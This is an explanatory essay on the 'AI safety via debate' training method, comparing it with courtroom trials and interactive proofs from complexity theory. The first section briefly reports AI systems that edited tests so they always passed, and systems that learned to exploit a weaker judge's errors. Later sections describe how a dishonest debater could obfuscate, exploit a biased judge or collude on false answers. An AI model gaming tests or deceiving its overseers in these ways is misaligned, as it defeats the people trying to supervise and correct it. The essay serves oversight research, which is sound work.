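# AI safety via debate as a trial and as an interactive proof

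## What is AI debate, and to what is it compared?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems. Two systems argue against each other about a question, and a judge, who may know far less than either of them, picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while at the AI company OpenAI. They hoped that training systems to win these debates would teach them to tell the truth, because a false claim gives the opponent something to attack.

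People usually explain AI debate by comparing it to a trial, in which advocates address a jury, or to an interactive proof. An interactive proof is a construction from theoretical computer science in which a weak but error-free verifier questions a powerful prover that it has no reason to trust. The two comparisons lead to different expectations about where debate will fail.

### The problem of supervision

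Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone or something has to tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a person can contribute. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do, such as how to label a photograph or pick up a block with a robotic gripper. For others, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. For a third group, a person cannot recognise success either, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language post about the paper, gives the examples of a computer security agent and an agent that coordinates a large set of industrial robots.

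Debate is for tasks of this last kind. If the judge cannot see a flaw, another system can point it out. That criticism may also have a flaw, which the first system can point out, and so on until the judge knows enough to decide.

In 2018 this was mostly a future need. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a more immediate case, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small decisions, most of them with several defensible options, and it has to follow rules that the task doesn't state. For instance, it should not compute statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then build the analysis on the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very difficult to judge directly. Poor supervision also has consequences beyond the task. Li and colleagues point to programming exercises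 in which AI systems learned to edit the tests so that they always passed, and to cases where the dishonesty then spread to settings unrelated to code.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a system in training discovers its judge's systematic errors (mistakes that recur under the same conditions) and learns to exploit them. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model rather than a person gives the rewards. The problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the system, as it will be for anyone who supervises increasingly capable AI.

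### The rules of the game

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge also needs instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest wording such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

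"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on holiday as its running example. One debater, Alice, answers "Alaska", and the other, Bob, answers "Bali". Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The judge had not thought of the passport, and now leans towards Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer believes that another statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge could have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening and sure of Alaska one statement later, each time without knowing a relevant fact.

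The debate leaves out many relevant points, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, that Alaska is pleasant in summer, and that Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a branching tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. A debater who leaves the path loses. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have conceded that Bali was a good enough answer to her opening. Irving and colleagues argue that one path can be evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose it. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go cannot evaluate their moves, but can count the score at the end and learn something about which of them is better.

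The full procedure runs only in training. The debaters play many rounds against copies of themselves, as the Go program AlphaZero did, and the verdicts serve as the reward. At deployment, the system gives its answer and the procedure stops after step 2, without an opponent or judge. The training is meant to produce a system whose first answer is one it could defend in a debate.

A person does not have to judge every round. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained one of the company's Gemini models to play two roles, a generator that solves mathematics problems and a critic that attacks the solutions. The judge was an existing, weaker Gemini model that stayed fixed throughout training. Their game differs from the 2018 rules because only the generator proposes an answer.

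Other researchers run debates without training an AI system, to find out whether the format helps judges reach the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) did this with debaters who were mostly members of a university debate team. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that is correct half the time. Such studies provide more evidence about how well judges decide than about what a system would learn from thousands of verdicts.

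### The central claim

AI safety via debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

A game from the same paper shows why they found this plausible. Alice and Bob can see a photograph and the judge cannot. Each may reveal one pixel, which the judge knows is genuine, but anything else they say may be false. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a small rectangle she has drawn. Bob is arguing that the photograph shows a dog, so he can't admit that the green is a cat's eye and calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that if it were grass, there would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie forces Bob to invent further facts, and the dispute narrows until Alice can settle it by revealing her pixel. OpenAI reported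 that the honest player tended to win, but these were informal games among its own staff.

The paper's one formal experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. Without that rule, it won 74.4% of the time. Both results support the claim, but the setting favoured it because the players could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them.

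Irving and colleagues called the claim empirical because its truth depends on the judge and the task, and no theorem describes how people respond to arguments. People may cling to what they already believe, or lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step in isolation. Bias remains a concern, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) addresses the problem that people often rely on biases that advanced systems may learn to exploit.

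Even if the claim holds, debate must meet three more conditions. First, when neither debater can gain by changing strategy (a Nash equilibrium), both should be telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, training has to come close to that equilibrium and stay there. Irving and colleagues sketch one way this could fail. Both debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to the first liar that reappears. Third, the resulting system should be about as capable as one trained without any safety measure, or developers will prefer the alternative.

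### Debate as an interactive proof

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science behind this comparison, sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 100 symbols, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than a million trillion trillion. Theorists use polynomial time as the standard test of whether a method is feasible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. The test is rough because, as Mole (2025) notes in *Computational Complexity*, the power need not be small.

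The class *P* contains the problems that some polynomial-time method can solve. The class *NP* contains problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. Mole gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but can be checked at a glance. *PSPACE* limits memory instead of time. To work out perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves, a program can try one line of play, erase it and try the next, so it needs little memory even if the search takes longer than the age of the universe.

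An *interactive proof* is an exchange of messages between a verifier restricted to polynomial time and a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier makes no mistakes but cannot trust the prover. A good protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one except with some small probability. The classic version has one prover, while debate has two with opposite aims. *How to Avoid Debate* describes debate as a model of interactive proofs in which competing provers try to convince a weak verifier. In Li and colleagues' version, completeness means that a debater with a true claim can always win by arguing honestly, and soundness means that an honest opponent can defeat a false claim with overwhelming probability.

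Irving and colleagues drew the comparison by replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time program. On its own, such a program can answer questions in P. It can answer questions in NP by checking a single system's answers, and all questions in PSPACE by judging debates in which both sides play optimally. They warned that these arguments are "analogies only", since they did not expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. They concluded that a judge's weakness need not, in principle, limit what debate can achieve. Later theorists have sought more from the mathematics, and Li and colleagues describe the aim as designing protocols with rigorous guarantees of correctness.

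### Debate as a trial

In *adversarial procedure*, opposing parties present evidence and arguments to a neutral arbiter, who decides between them. Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025) contrasts this with inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge leads the inquiry, gathers evidence and questions the witnesses. The United States, the United Kingdom and India lean towards the adversarial model, while France and Italy lean towards the inquisitorial one, and most countries mix the two. The *fact-finder* decides what happened. FindLaw's *Trier Of Fact* defines this as the jury in a jury trial and the judge in a trial without one. The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the fact-finder cannot decide. According to a legal dictionary quoted in New York State Courts' *What is burden of proof?*, this covers cases where evidence is lacking and cases where the answer is "simply too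 difficult to find".

OpenAI's post compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. The judge may understand less than either debater and still see which has the better argument. Teachers still use this comparison. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?*, for example, notes that jurors are not experts in law or forensics, yet the public trusts them to reach a verdict from the arguments.

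Irving and colleagues considered legal argument a useful analogy for the same reason, and thought that knowing when it succeeds or fails at reaching the truth would help in designing debates. But they noted that a debater, unlike an advocate with a side to defend, chooses its own answer and may choose the same one as its opponent, so the rules don't force either debater to lie. A debater can also win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, even if all the others are sound, which they suspected human judges would find unintuitive.

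Later experiments made debate somewhat more like a trial. Michael and colleagues assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one, to see whether judges picked the right answer. They also considered the inquisitorial alternative, a neutral AI magistrate, but thought it would help little because developers would first have to solve the original problem of how to train an AI to seek the truth.

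| | AI debate | Trial | Interactive proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argues | Two debaters | Opposing advocates | Competing provers |
| Who decides | The judge, a person or weaker model | The fact-finder, usually a jury | A polynomial-time verifier |
| What governs the exchange | The rules of the game | Rules of procedure and evidence, which the trial judge enforces | The protocol |
| If the decider is unsure | The judge must still pick a winner | The side with the burden of proof loses | Cannot arise: the verifier always accepts or rejects |

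The word "judge" is misleading here because the judge of a debate corresponds to the jury in a trial. The trial judge's nearest counterpart is whoever writes and enforces the debate's rules.

### Testing a comparison

A comparison can be useful for teaching but not for prediction. To test whether comparing debate to a trial or an interactive proof has predictive value, one can ask three questions about each comparison for every known way debate fails. Could someone relying on the comparison have named the failure before anyone saw it? Could they have said when it would not occur? Does the comparison suggest a remedy?

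Critics of adversarial litigation have long complained, as Michael and colleagues recount, that the outcome depends partly on which side has the more skilled advocate. Someone who thinks of debate as a trial would therefore expect a strong debater to win some cases it should lose, and would expect this to happen less when the opponents are well matched. They would recommend matching opponents in skill, which is easy with AI because one model can play both sides. Experiments could show these predictions to be wrong.

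Predictions from the comparison to interactive proofs come mostly from its assumptions. The 2018 theorem requires debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never errs, and no real debate has either, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Debate might still work, but if it does not, the theorem alone does not show what will go wrong.

Predictions also need to be dated and precise. Once the result is known, almost anyone can find a courtroom parallel or a violated assumption. "The debaters may mislead the judge" fits nearly every bad outcome, so the most informative part of a prediction is the conditions under which a failure should *not* appear. Irving and colleagues had already listed biased judges, debates too long to follow and unstable training among their worries in 2018, so a comparison should be credited only for what it adds to that list.

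## What does the interactive-proof comparison prove?

Under ideal conditions, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to two debaters. The proof is short, and most of it dates from the 1970s. The conditions matter more for predicting how real debates will go wrong, because each points to a failure that may appear when it doesn't hold.

### From judging alone to hearing a debate

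Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, H, which reads a statement and outputs one bit for "true" or "false". Only the judge's computing power is limited, since the debaters may use as much as they like.

On its own, H can only solve problems in P. If Alice can give H evidence x to check, H can solve problems in NP. The answer to a question q is then yes exactly when there is an x that H accepts. Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where ∃ means "there is".

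For other questions, nobody knows of any evidence that H could check unaided. Suppose an engineer has a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables, and asks whether some formula of at most k symbols always gives the same result. Alice can offer a short formula x, but H cannot compare the two formulas on all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Bob can name an input y on which they differ, if there is one, and H then only has to evaluate both formulas on y. The answer is yes when there is an x such that for all y, H accepts, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a retrospective on the complexity theorist Larry Stockmeyer, lists a version of this problem among the hardest that one claim and one reply can settle.

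The order of the statements matters. Let x and y be single bits, and let H accept when they differ. If Alice has to choose first, Bob wins by copying her bit, but if Bob chooses first, Alice wins by picking the other bit.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all", and the judge can settle harder questions:

| Statements the judge hears | The answer is yes when | Class | Closest form of training |
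|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Supervised learning |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The rows with a fixed number of statements form the *polynomial hierarchy*, which Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer introduced in 1972. If P equals NP, every level collapses to P, as Fortnow recounts, and H could have answered all those questions alone. Most theorists expect that this collapse does not happen, but nobody has proved that all the levels differ.

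### The theorem and its proof

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proves that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the correct answer.

Irving and colleagues prove in two sentences that debate can decide any PSPACE problem. They cite a textbook result that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent formula of the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, and observe that a debate before H decides whether such a formula is true. Alice picks the values of the variables marked ∃, and Bob picks those marked ∀. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the formula is true, and otherwise Bob can win whatever Alice does.

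The textbook result takes more work to prove. Suppose a program has s bits of memory, where s is polynomial in the length of the question, and a snapshot records the program's entire state in s bits. There are at most 2ˢ different snapshots, so a program that runs for more than 2ˢ steps must repeat one and will then loop forever. Claiming that the program answers yes therefore means claiming that it gets from its starting snapshot to an accepting one within 2ˢ steps.

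If Alice makes this claim, she has to write down the snapshot at the halfway point, which splits her claim into two, one about each half of the run. If the original claim is false, at least one of the two new claims is false, and Bob names a false one. Alice then gives the snapshot at the midpoint of that half, Bob names a false quarter, and so on. After s rounds they disagree about two neighbouring snapshots, and H checks whether a single step of the program leads from the first to the second.

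In lecture slides, Ziegler writes each round as a formula: there is a midpoint such that the program gets from the start to the end of each half. Writing out the two halves separately would double the formula's length in every round, but letting Bob choose between them keeps the length polynomial.

Under these rules, debate cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out who wins under optimal play, just as it can for a board game with a limited number of moves. PSPACE is still a large class, and it includes problems such as simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays short.

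A person is not a program, so theorists often add an *oracle* to the model, a black box that answers questions of judgement but can't be inspected. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the 2018 theorem still holds with an oracle, while the matching theorem for a single prover does not. Two debaters are enough because the halving argument narrows their dispute to one step, and if that step is a question to the oracle, the judge can ask it and learn who was right. This makes the theorem more relevant to human judgement than it first appears. However, the oracle's answers are correct by definition, so the model covers a judge whose reasoning is opaque but not one who is mistaken.

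### Counting primes

Irving and colleagues illustrated the method with the problem of counting the primes below some limit. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round, she must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob names a half for which her count is wrong.

| Round | Alice's claim | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob names |
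|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 primes from 0 to 15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 2 | 3 primes from 8 to 15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 3 | 2 primes from 12 to 15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 4 | 1 prime from 14 to 15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the claim before it, and then that 15 is 3 × 5 and so not prime, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts have to add up, so in every round her count for at least one half would still have been false. If she had claimed six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to name.

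The judge's work grows slowly. For numbers of up to 1,000 bits, the debate takes 1,000 rounds of simple arithmetic and one test of whether a number is prime. The debaters' work grows much faster, because Bob must know the true counts to be sure of naming a false half. The best counting method Irving and colleagues knew of would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish. If Alice hides a single extra prime and Bob guesses, his chance of finding it is 1 in 16 in the small game and 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in the large one.

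### Older games before a judge

The mathematics is much older than AI debate. *Alternation*, by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981), defined a machine with two kinds of branching. An existential branch succeeds if at least one continuation does, and a universal branch succeeds only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial memory. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) credits them with first asking, in different terms, what unlimited provers can establish before a polynomial-time verifier. Thirteen years before the debate proposal, Fortnow described their machine as a game in which two players take turns writing bits and a polynomial-time "judge" reads the bits and picks the winner.

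*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) describes a model even closer to AI debate. In one version, a polynomial-time verifier consults two all-powerful provers. One is honest and the other may cheat, but the verifier does not know which is which. It shows them a position in a board game and asks who will win. It accepts their answer if they agree. Otherwise it makes them play the game out, and the loser must be the cheat, because the honest prover backs the winning side and plays perfectly. The method also works with many cheats and one honest prover, since the verifier can make any two that disagree play each other and discard the loser. Feige and colleagues proved that in the main version of their model, the verifier can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

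Feige and colleagues motivated their model with a trial in which two lawyers who know every detail of a case argue before a judge with little time. One lawyer wants the judge to learn the facts, because then his client will win, and the other wants to fool the judge. Complexity theorists were comparing such games to trials thirty years before the 2018 paper. But Feige and colleagues assumed that one of the lawyers was truthful, while Irving and colleagues hoped that training would make debaters truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* calls this the most worrying assumption behind debate.

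### How much must the judge read?

A polynomial-time judge may still have a lot to read. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagined a voter too busy to catch more than a few sound bites of a political debate. They proved that a verifier can decide any PSPACE problem, with a small chance of error, by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the debate. The players must write their statements in a code that makes these spot checks informative.

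In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much a verifier must read if it uses no randomness and never errs. They defined the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits that such a verifier must read from the transcript and the question combined.

Their main device is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out every intermediate value of a computation, represented as a circuit of simple logic gates. Bob points to one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that gate's output and its two inputs. A pointer to one of m gates takes log₂ m bits, so the verifier reads log₂ m + 3 bits in total, or 13 bits for a circuit of 1,024 gates.

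Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied the device to the judge itself. Alice adds the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. A polynomial-time judge has a circuit of polynomial size, so the verifier reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, n. It cannot do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of the question, it has to read at least log₂ n bits, and tossing coins would lower this minimum by at most three. Condon and colleagues needed only a constant number because their verifier already had the whole question and they counted only the bits it read from the debate.

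For a question a million bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the number of queries at around 20, however hard the problem. That figure is the minimum, since log₂ of a million is about 20. The actual number depends on the judge's circuit, and a circuit of a trillion gates would require 43. Both numbers are tiny compared with the length of the transcript.

The full theorem is that the problems with logarithmic query complexity are exactly those in *PSPACE/poly*. The suffix refers to *advice*, an extra string of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. All million-bit questions, for example, come with the same string. The theorem includes advice because the definition of query complexity permits a different verifier for each length, even if no single program could generate them all. A verifier that reads only a few bits can encounter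 only polynomially many sequences of answers, so the advice can be a table listing which bit to read after each sequence and which verdict to give at the end. The theorem provides no way of finding this table, but ordinary PSPACE problems need no advice.

This result is more informative about the judge's time than the 2018 theorem, but harder to apply to people, because the debaters need the judge's circuit and nobody has one for a human. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list opaque verifiers, such as large language models, among their open problems. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading.

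### What to expect when an assumption fails

The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have opposed interests, have unlimited computing power and play optimally, that the judge never errs, that every dispute ends in a step the judge can check, and that the computation under debate is deterministic. Real debates may violate any of these assumptions, and each violation suggests a different way debate could fail.

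*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls unlimited computing power too strong an assumption. When debaters have limited computing power, some false claims will probably survive because the opponent cannot find the error, as with the hidden prime. Li and colleagues note that such obfuscated arguments defeat the existing protocol even when the debaters are equally powerful. In a 2018 online discussion with Irving and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that Alice could also run a long computation before the debate and then lie about the result, because Bob would have no time to repeat it.

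Unlimited computing power makes optimal play possible, but debaters still have to learn it in training. A single mistake can lose the debate for the debater with the true claim. In the prime game, if Bob had named the range from 0 to 7 in the first round, where Alice's count was correct, she could have counted honestly from then on and won with a false total. Suppose that only one half is false in each round and that Bob names it 99% of the time. He gets through 100 rounds without a mistake only 37% of the time. We should therefore expect nearly perfect debaters to lose long debates that they ought to win. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters close to optimal play would still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but conceded that this was "far from a solid argument".

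The judge in the theorem makes no mistakes, and whoever applies the theorem can choose a judge that suits the problem. A small systematic error can undo the theorem's guarantee. Suppose the judge of the prime game classifies every number from 0 to 15 correctly except 15, which it believes is prime. Alice can claim seven primes, put the extra one at 15, and count honestly everywhere else, and Bob has no winning reply. If Alice truthfully claims six, Bob can steer the debate to 15 and win. The judge is right about 94% of the individual numbers but gets the total wrong every time, because the debaters play well. Stronger debaters should therefore make such errors more damaging.

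Random errors matter too, especially if the judge reads very little. A judge who misreads one bit in a hundred will make at least one mistake in about 35% of 43-bit checks. Irving and colleagues suggested that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity would limit debate, but whether people are above that threshold is an empirical question.

Some disputes may never narrow to a step the judge can check. If an argument combines evidence by a simple operation such as addition, the opposing debater can challenge one item at a time. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether this would work for other ways of weighing evidence, or for arguments that use concepts the judge doesn't understand. The judge also needs access to the facts that would settle the dispute. Debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Where these conditions fail,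 the judge will probably decide based on impressions.

The theorem lets the debate grow with the question and the answer, but people have limited patience. In the 2018 discussion, a commenter predicted that short debates would favour answers with short defences. A system that writes software might then aim for small or fast programs, because these qualities are easier to demonstrate than good design. Geoffrey Irving agreed there would be a bias, but replied that one could also call it a bias "towards answers that we can be confident of".

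Irving and colleagues proposed letting a debater win by showing that a question is too hard to settle in the time available. For example, Alice could claim that a game is too long to resolve in a 100-move debate. She then tries to prolong the game while Bob tries to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her. Otherwise, she has justified her answer of "I don't know". This could keep some long disputes from ending in a wrong verdict, but debate would be useless if debaters could win on every question this way.

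If the debaters' interests are not opposed, neither has a reason to expose the other's lies. In the protocol of Feige and colleagues, the verifier accepts any answer that both provers give, without playing the game, so provers who agreed on a false answer would always get it accepted. We should therefore expect debaters to agree on false answers, which is hard to notice because no dispute takes place. A well-meant change to the rules can create this danger. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but objected that the debaters could then collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

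### Why the theorem is a limit and not a forecast

The theorem establishes that a suitable judge and winning strategies exist. It gives no estimate of how likely training is to find those strategies, and no error rate for debaters who fall short of them. It therefore sets an upper limit on what debate can do, and a particular debate may achieve far less. Anyone who relies on debate has to defend the assumptions separately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out such assumptions as part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe.

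The gap can be wide if the sixth assumption, that the computation is deterministic, is false. To settle a dispute about a long simulation, Alice gives its state at the midpoint and the end, Bob picks the half he says is false, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. This works only if each state has exactly one correct successor. Irving and colleagues pointed out that if the simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random events herself, so that every step is plausible but the outcome is extraordinarily unlikely.

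A gambler wins or loses a dollar on each of 100 fair coin tosses. Someone asks for a typical result, and Alice answers that the gambler ends up 100 dollars ahead, having been 50 dollars ahead after 50 tosses and 25 ahead after 25. Whichever half Bob names, the debate ends at a single toss that the gambler won, which is not suspicious. Yet the chance of winning all 100 is less than one in a million trillion trillion. In this case, we can use the mathematics to predict unusually precisely what kind of question will cause trouble, how a dishonest debater will exploit it, and where the problem will not occur.

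Formally, stochastic simulation is still within PSPACE. The question can include a *random seed*, a number that fixes every chance event in advance, so that only one outcome is correct. But the debaters would have to learn to predict the consequences of that particular seed. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably beyond any practical system, especially if small differences early in the simulation have large effects later.

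They considered two other remedies. Bob could point to a quantity that develops implausibly, such as the gambler's share of wins. This would expose Alice's story about the coin, but they doubted that every misleading simulation would have such a sign. Alternatively, Bob could present a second plausible run that leads to a different conclusion. That might show that single runs cannot settle the question, but a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a reasonable sample. They left open the problem of how to design a natural debate protocol for stochastic simulation.

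## What does the trial comparison predict, and how well do trials find the truth?

The 2018 theorem assumes a judge that never errs, which no court has ever had. Jurors can be gullible or biased, and they often have to decide matters they don't understand. Defenders of adversarial trials argue that competing advocates make up for these weaknesses. Economists' mathematical models of this argument are more encouraging than lawyers' and psychologists' measurements of how real and simulated juries decide.

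### What can a fact-finder learn from biased sources?

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can hide facts but cannot invent them. For example, a seller can keep quiet about a standard that a product fails but cannot claim that the product passes.

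One interested party may be enough to bring out the truth if the decision-maker is sufficiently sceptical. Suppose an inspector's report scores a used car from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The seller can show the report or withhold it, but cannot forge it. The buyer will pay $1,000 for each point she expects the car to have, so she has to work out what score to expect if the seller withholds the report.

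| Scores that silence could mean | Her offer for a car without a report | Sellers who gain by showing the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $3,000 | Those with a 4 or 5 |
| 1 to 3 | $2,000 | Those with a 3 |
| 1 or 2 | $1,500 | Those with a 2 |
| 1 | $1,000 | None |

Each time the better sellers show their reports, the buyer thinks less of the cars whose sellers stay silent, so the next group of sellers has a reason to show theirs too. Economists call this *unravelling*. The buyer ends up knowing every car's score, even though the sellers of bad cars would have preferred to hide theirs.

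This requires a sophisticated buyer, one who knows that a report exists, what scores it could contain and what the seller wants. If half of all sellers had no report, sellers would often be silent for that reason alone. The buyer would then offer about $2,570 for a car without a report, and sellers with a score of 1 or 2 could withhold their reports and pass as sellers who had none.

A naive buyer treats silence as no information, so she offers $3,000 for every car without a report and overpays for the worst ones. But suppose a rival dealer has a copy of the report and wants the price to be low. He will show it to her whenever the score is 1 or 2, and the seller will show it whenever the score is 4 or 5. If neither shows it, the score is 3, as she assumed. She then has the right score for every car, even though she infers nothing from silence.

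The rival helps only because his interests are opposed to the seller's. A co-owner of the car would hide the same reports as the seller. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

This is good news for AI debate, because a zero-sum game guarantees opposed interests. However, the model also requires statements that the decision-maker can verify. A judge can verify revealed pixels of a photograph or quotes from a searchable document, but not most of what a debater might say about, for instance, the design of a large program.

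### How can a biased jury reach the right answer?

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, assume an even weaker fact-finder, a jury that is both naive and biased. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes their model as a game with a coin. The fact in dispute is p, the chance that the coin lands heads. Both litigants know p, but the jury has to estimate it. The plaintiff wants a high estimate and the defendant wants a low one. Each tosses the coin in private, at a fixed cost per toss. The plaintiff then shows the jury only heads, and the defendant shows only tails.

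The jury makes two mistakes. It treats the tosses it sees as a random sample, and it arrives with a prior belief, as if it had already seen *a* heads and *b* tails. If the litigants show it *h* heads and *t* tails, its estimate is:

(a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

The jury's estimate is still correct. If the coin favours heads, each head costs the plaintiff less than each tail costs the defendant. Each side keeps tossing until another piece of evidence would cost more than it is worth. When both stop, (a + h)/(b + t) equals p/(1 − p), so the jury's estimate is exactly p.

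Suppose p is 75%, but the jury begins with a = 2 and b = 6, as if the coin favoured tails. If each side values moving the estimate from 0 to 1 at the cost of 320 tosses, the plaintiff will show 43 heads and the defendant 9 tails. The evidence is then 83% heads, and the jury's bias lowers the estimate to 45 out of 60, or 75%. The bias cancels out because the defendant, whom it favours, tosses the coin less.

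The result depends on both litigants producing evidence, and on the form of the bias. Botelho recounts a 2000 reply by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino, in which the bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding to it. They found that advocacy then fails to remove the bias and can make it worse. In a simple version of the coin game, a jury with no prior belief counts every head twice. If the coin is fair, the litigants show equal numbers of heads and tails, and the jury concludes that the chance of heads is 67%. More evidence doesn't help, because the jury misreads it in the same way.

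Unequal costs also distort the estimate. If the plaintiff's tosses cost half as much as the defendant's, the original jury estimates the odds of heads at twice their true value. When the true chance is 75% (odds of 3 to 1), the jury's estimate is 86% (6 to 1).

### Why pay two partisans instead of one neutral investigator?

In both models, the parties already have the facts or can buy them at a known price. Often, someone first needs an incentive to look for them. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that two partisans will search more cheaply than one neutral investigator. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, explained why with a simple model. A decision-maker can move a policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. There may be evidence for each direction, and she wants someone to search for both kinds. She can't write a contract that pays for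 evidence, so she has to make the pay depend on her decision.

If a single investigator finds two conflicting pieces of evidence, they cancel out, and the decision-maker leaves the policy alone, just as she would if the investigator had found nothing. The second search can therefore destroy the value of the first.

Suppose each search costs K and has a 40% chance of success. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the policy changes will earn it 40% of the time after one search and 48% of the time after two. Because the second search adds eight percentage points, the bonus must be at least 12.5K to make that search worthwhile, and the expected payment is 6K. An advocate for one direction wins when his search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2K is enough to make his search worthwhile, and the expected payment for two advocates is 2K. If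 each search succeeded more than half the time, a second search would make the neutral investigator less likely to earn the bonus, so no bonus of this kind would work.

The argument fits AI debate unusually well because a debater's only reward is the verdict. It also gives a reason to prefer debate to the neutral AI magistrate that Michael and colleagues considered. But the fact-finder in the model understands all the evidence she receives and makes the best decision that evidence allows. In Beniers and colleagues' version, the advocates also cannot forge or conceal evidence.

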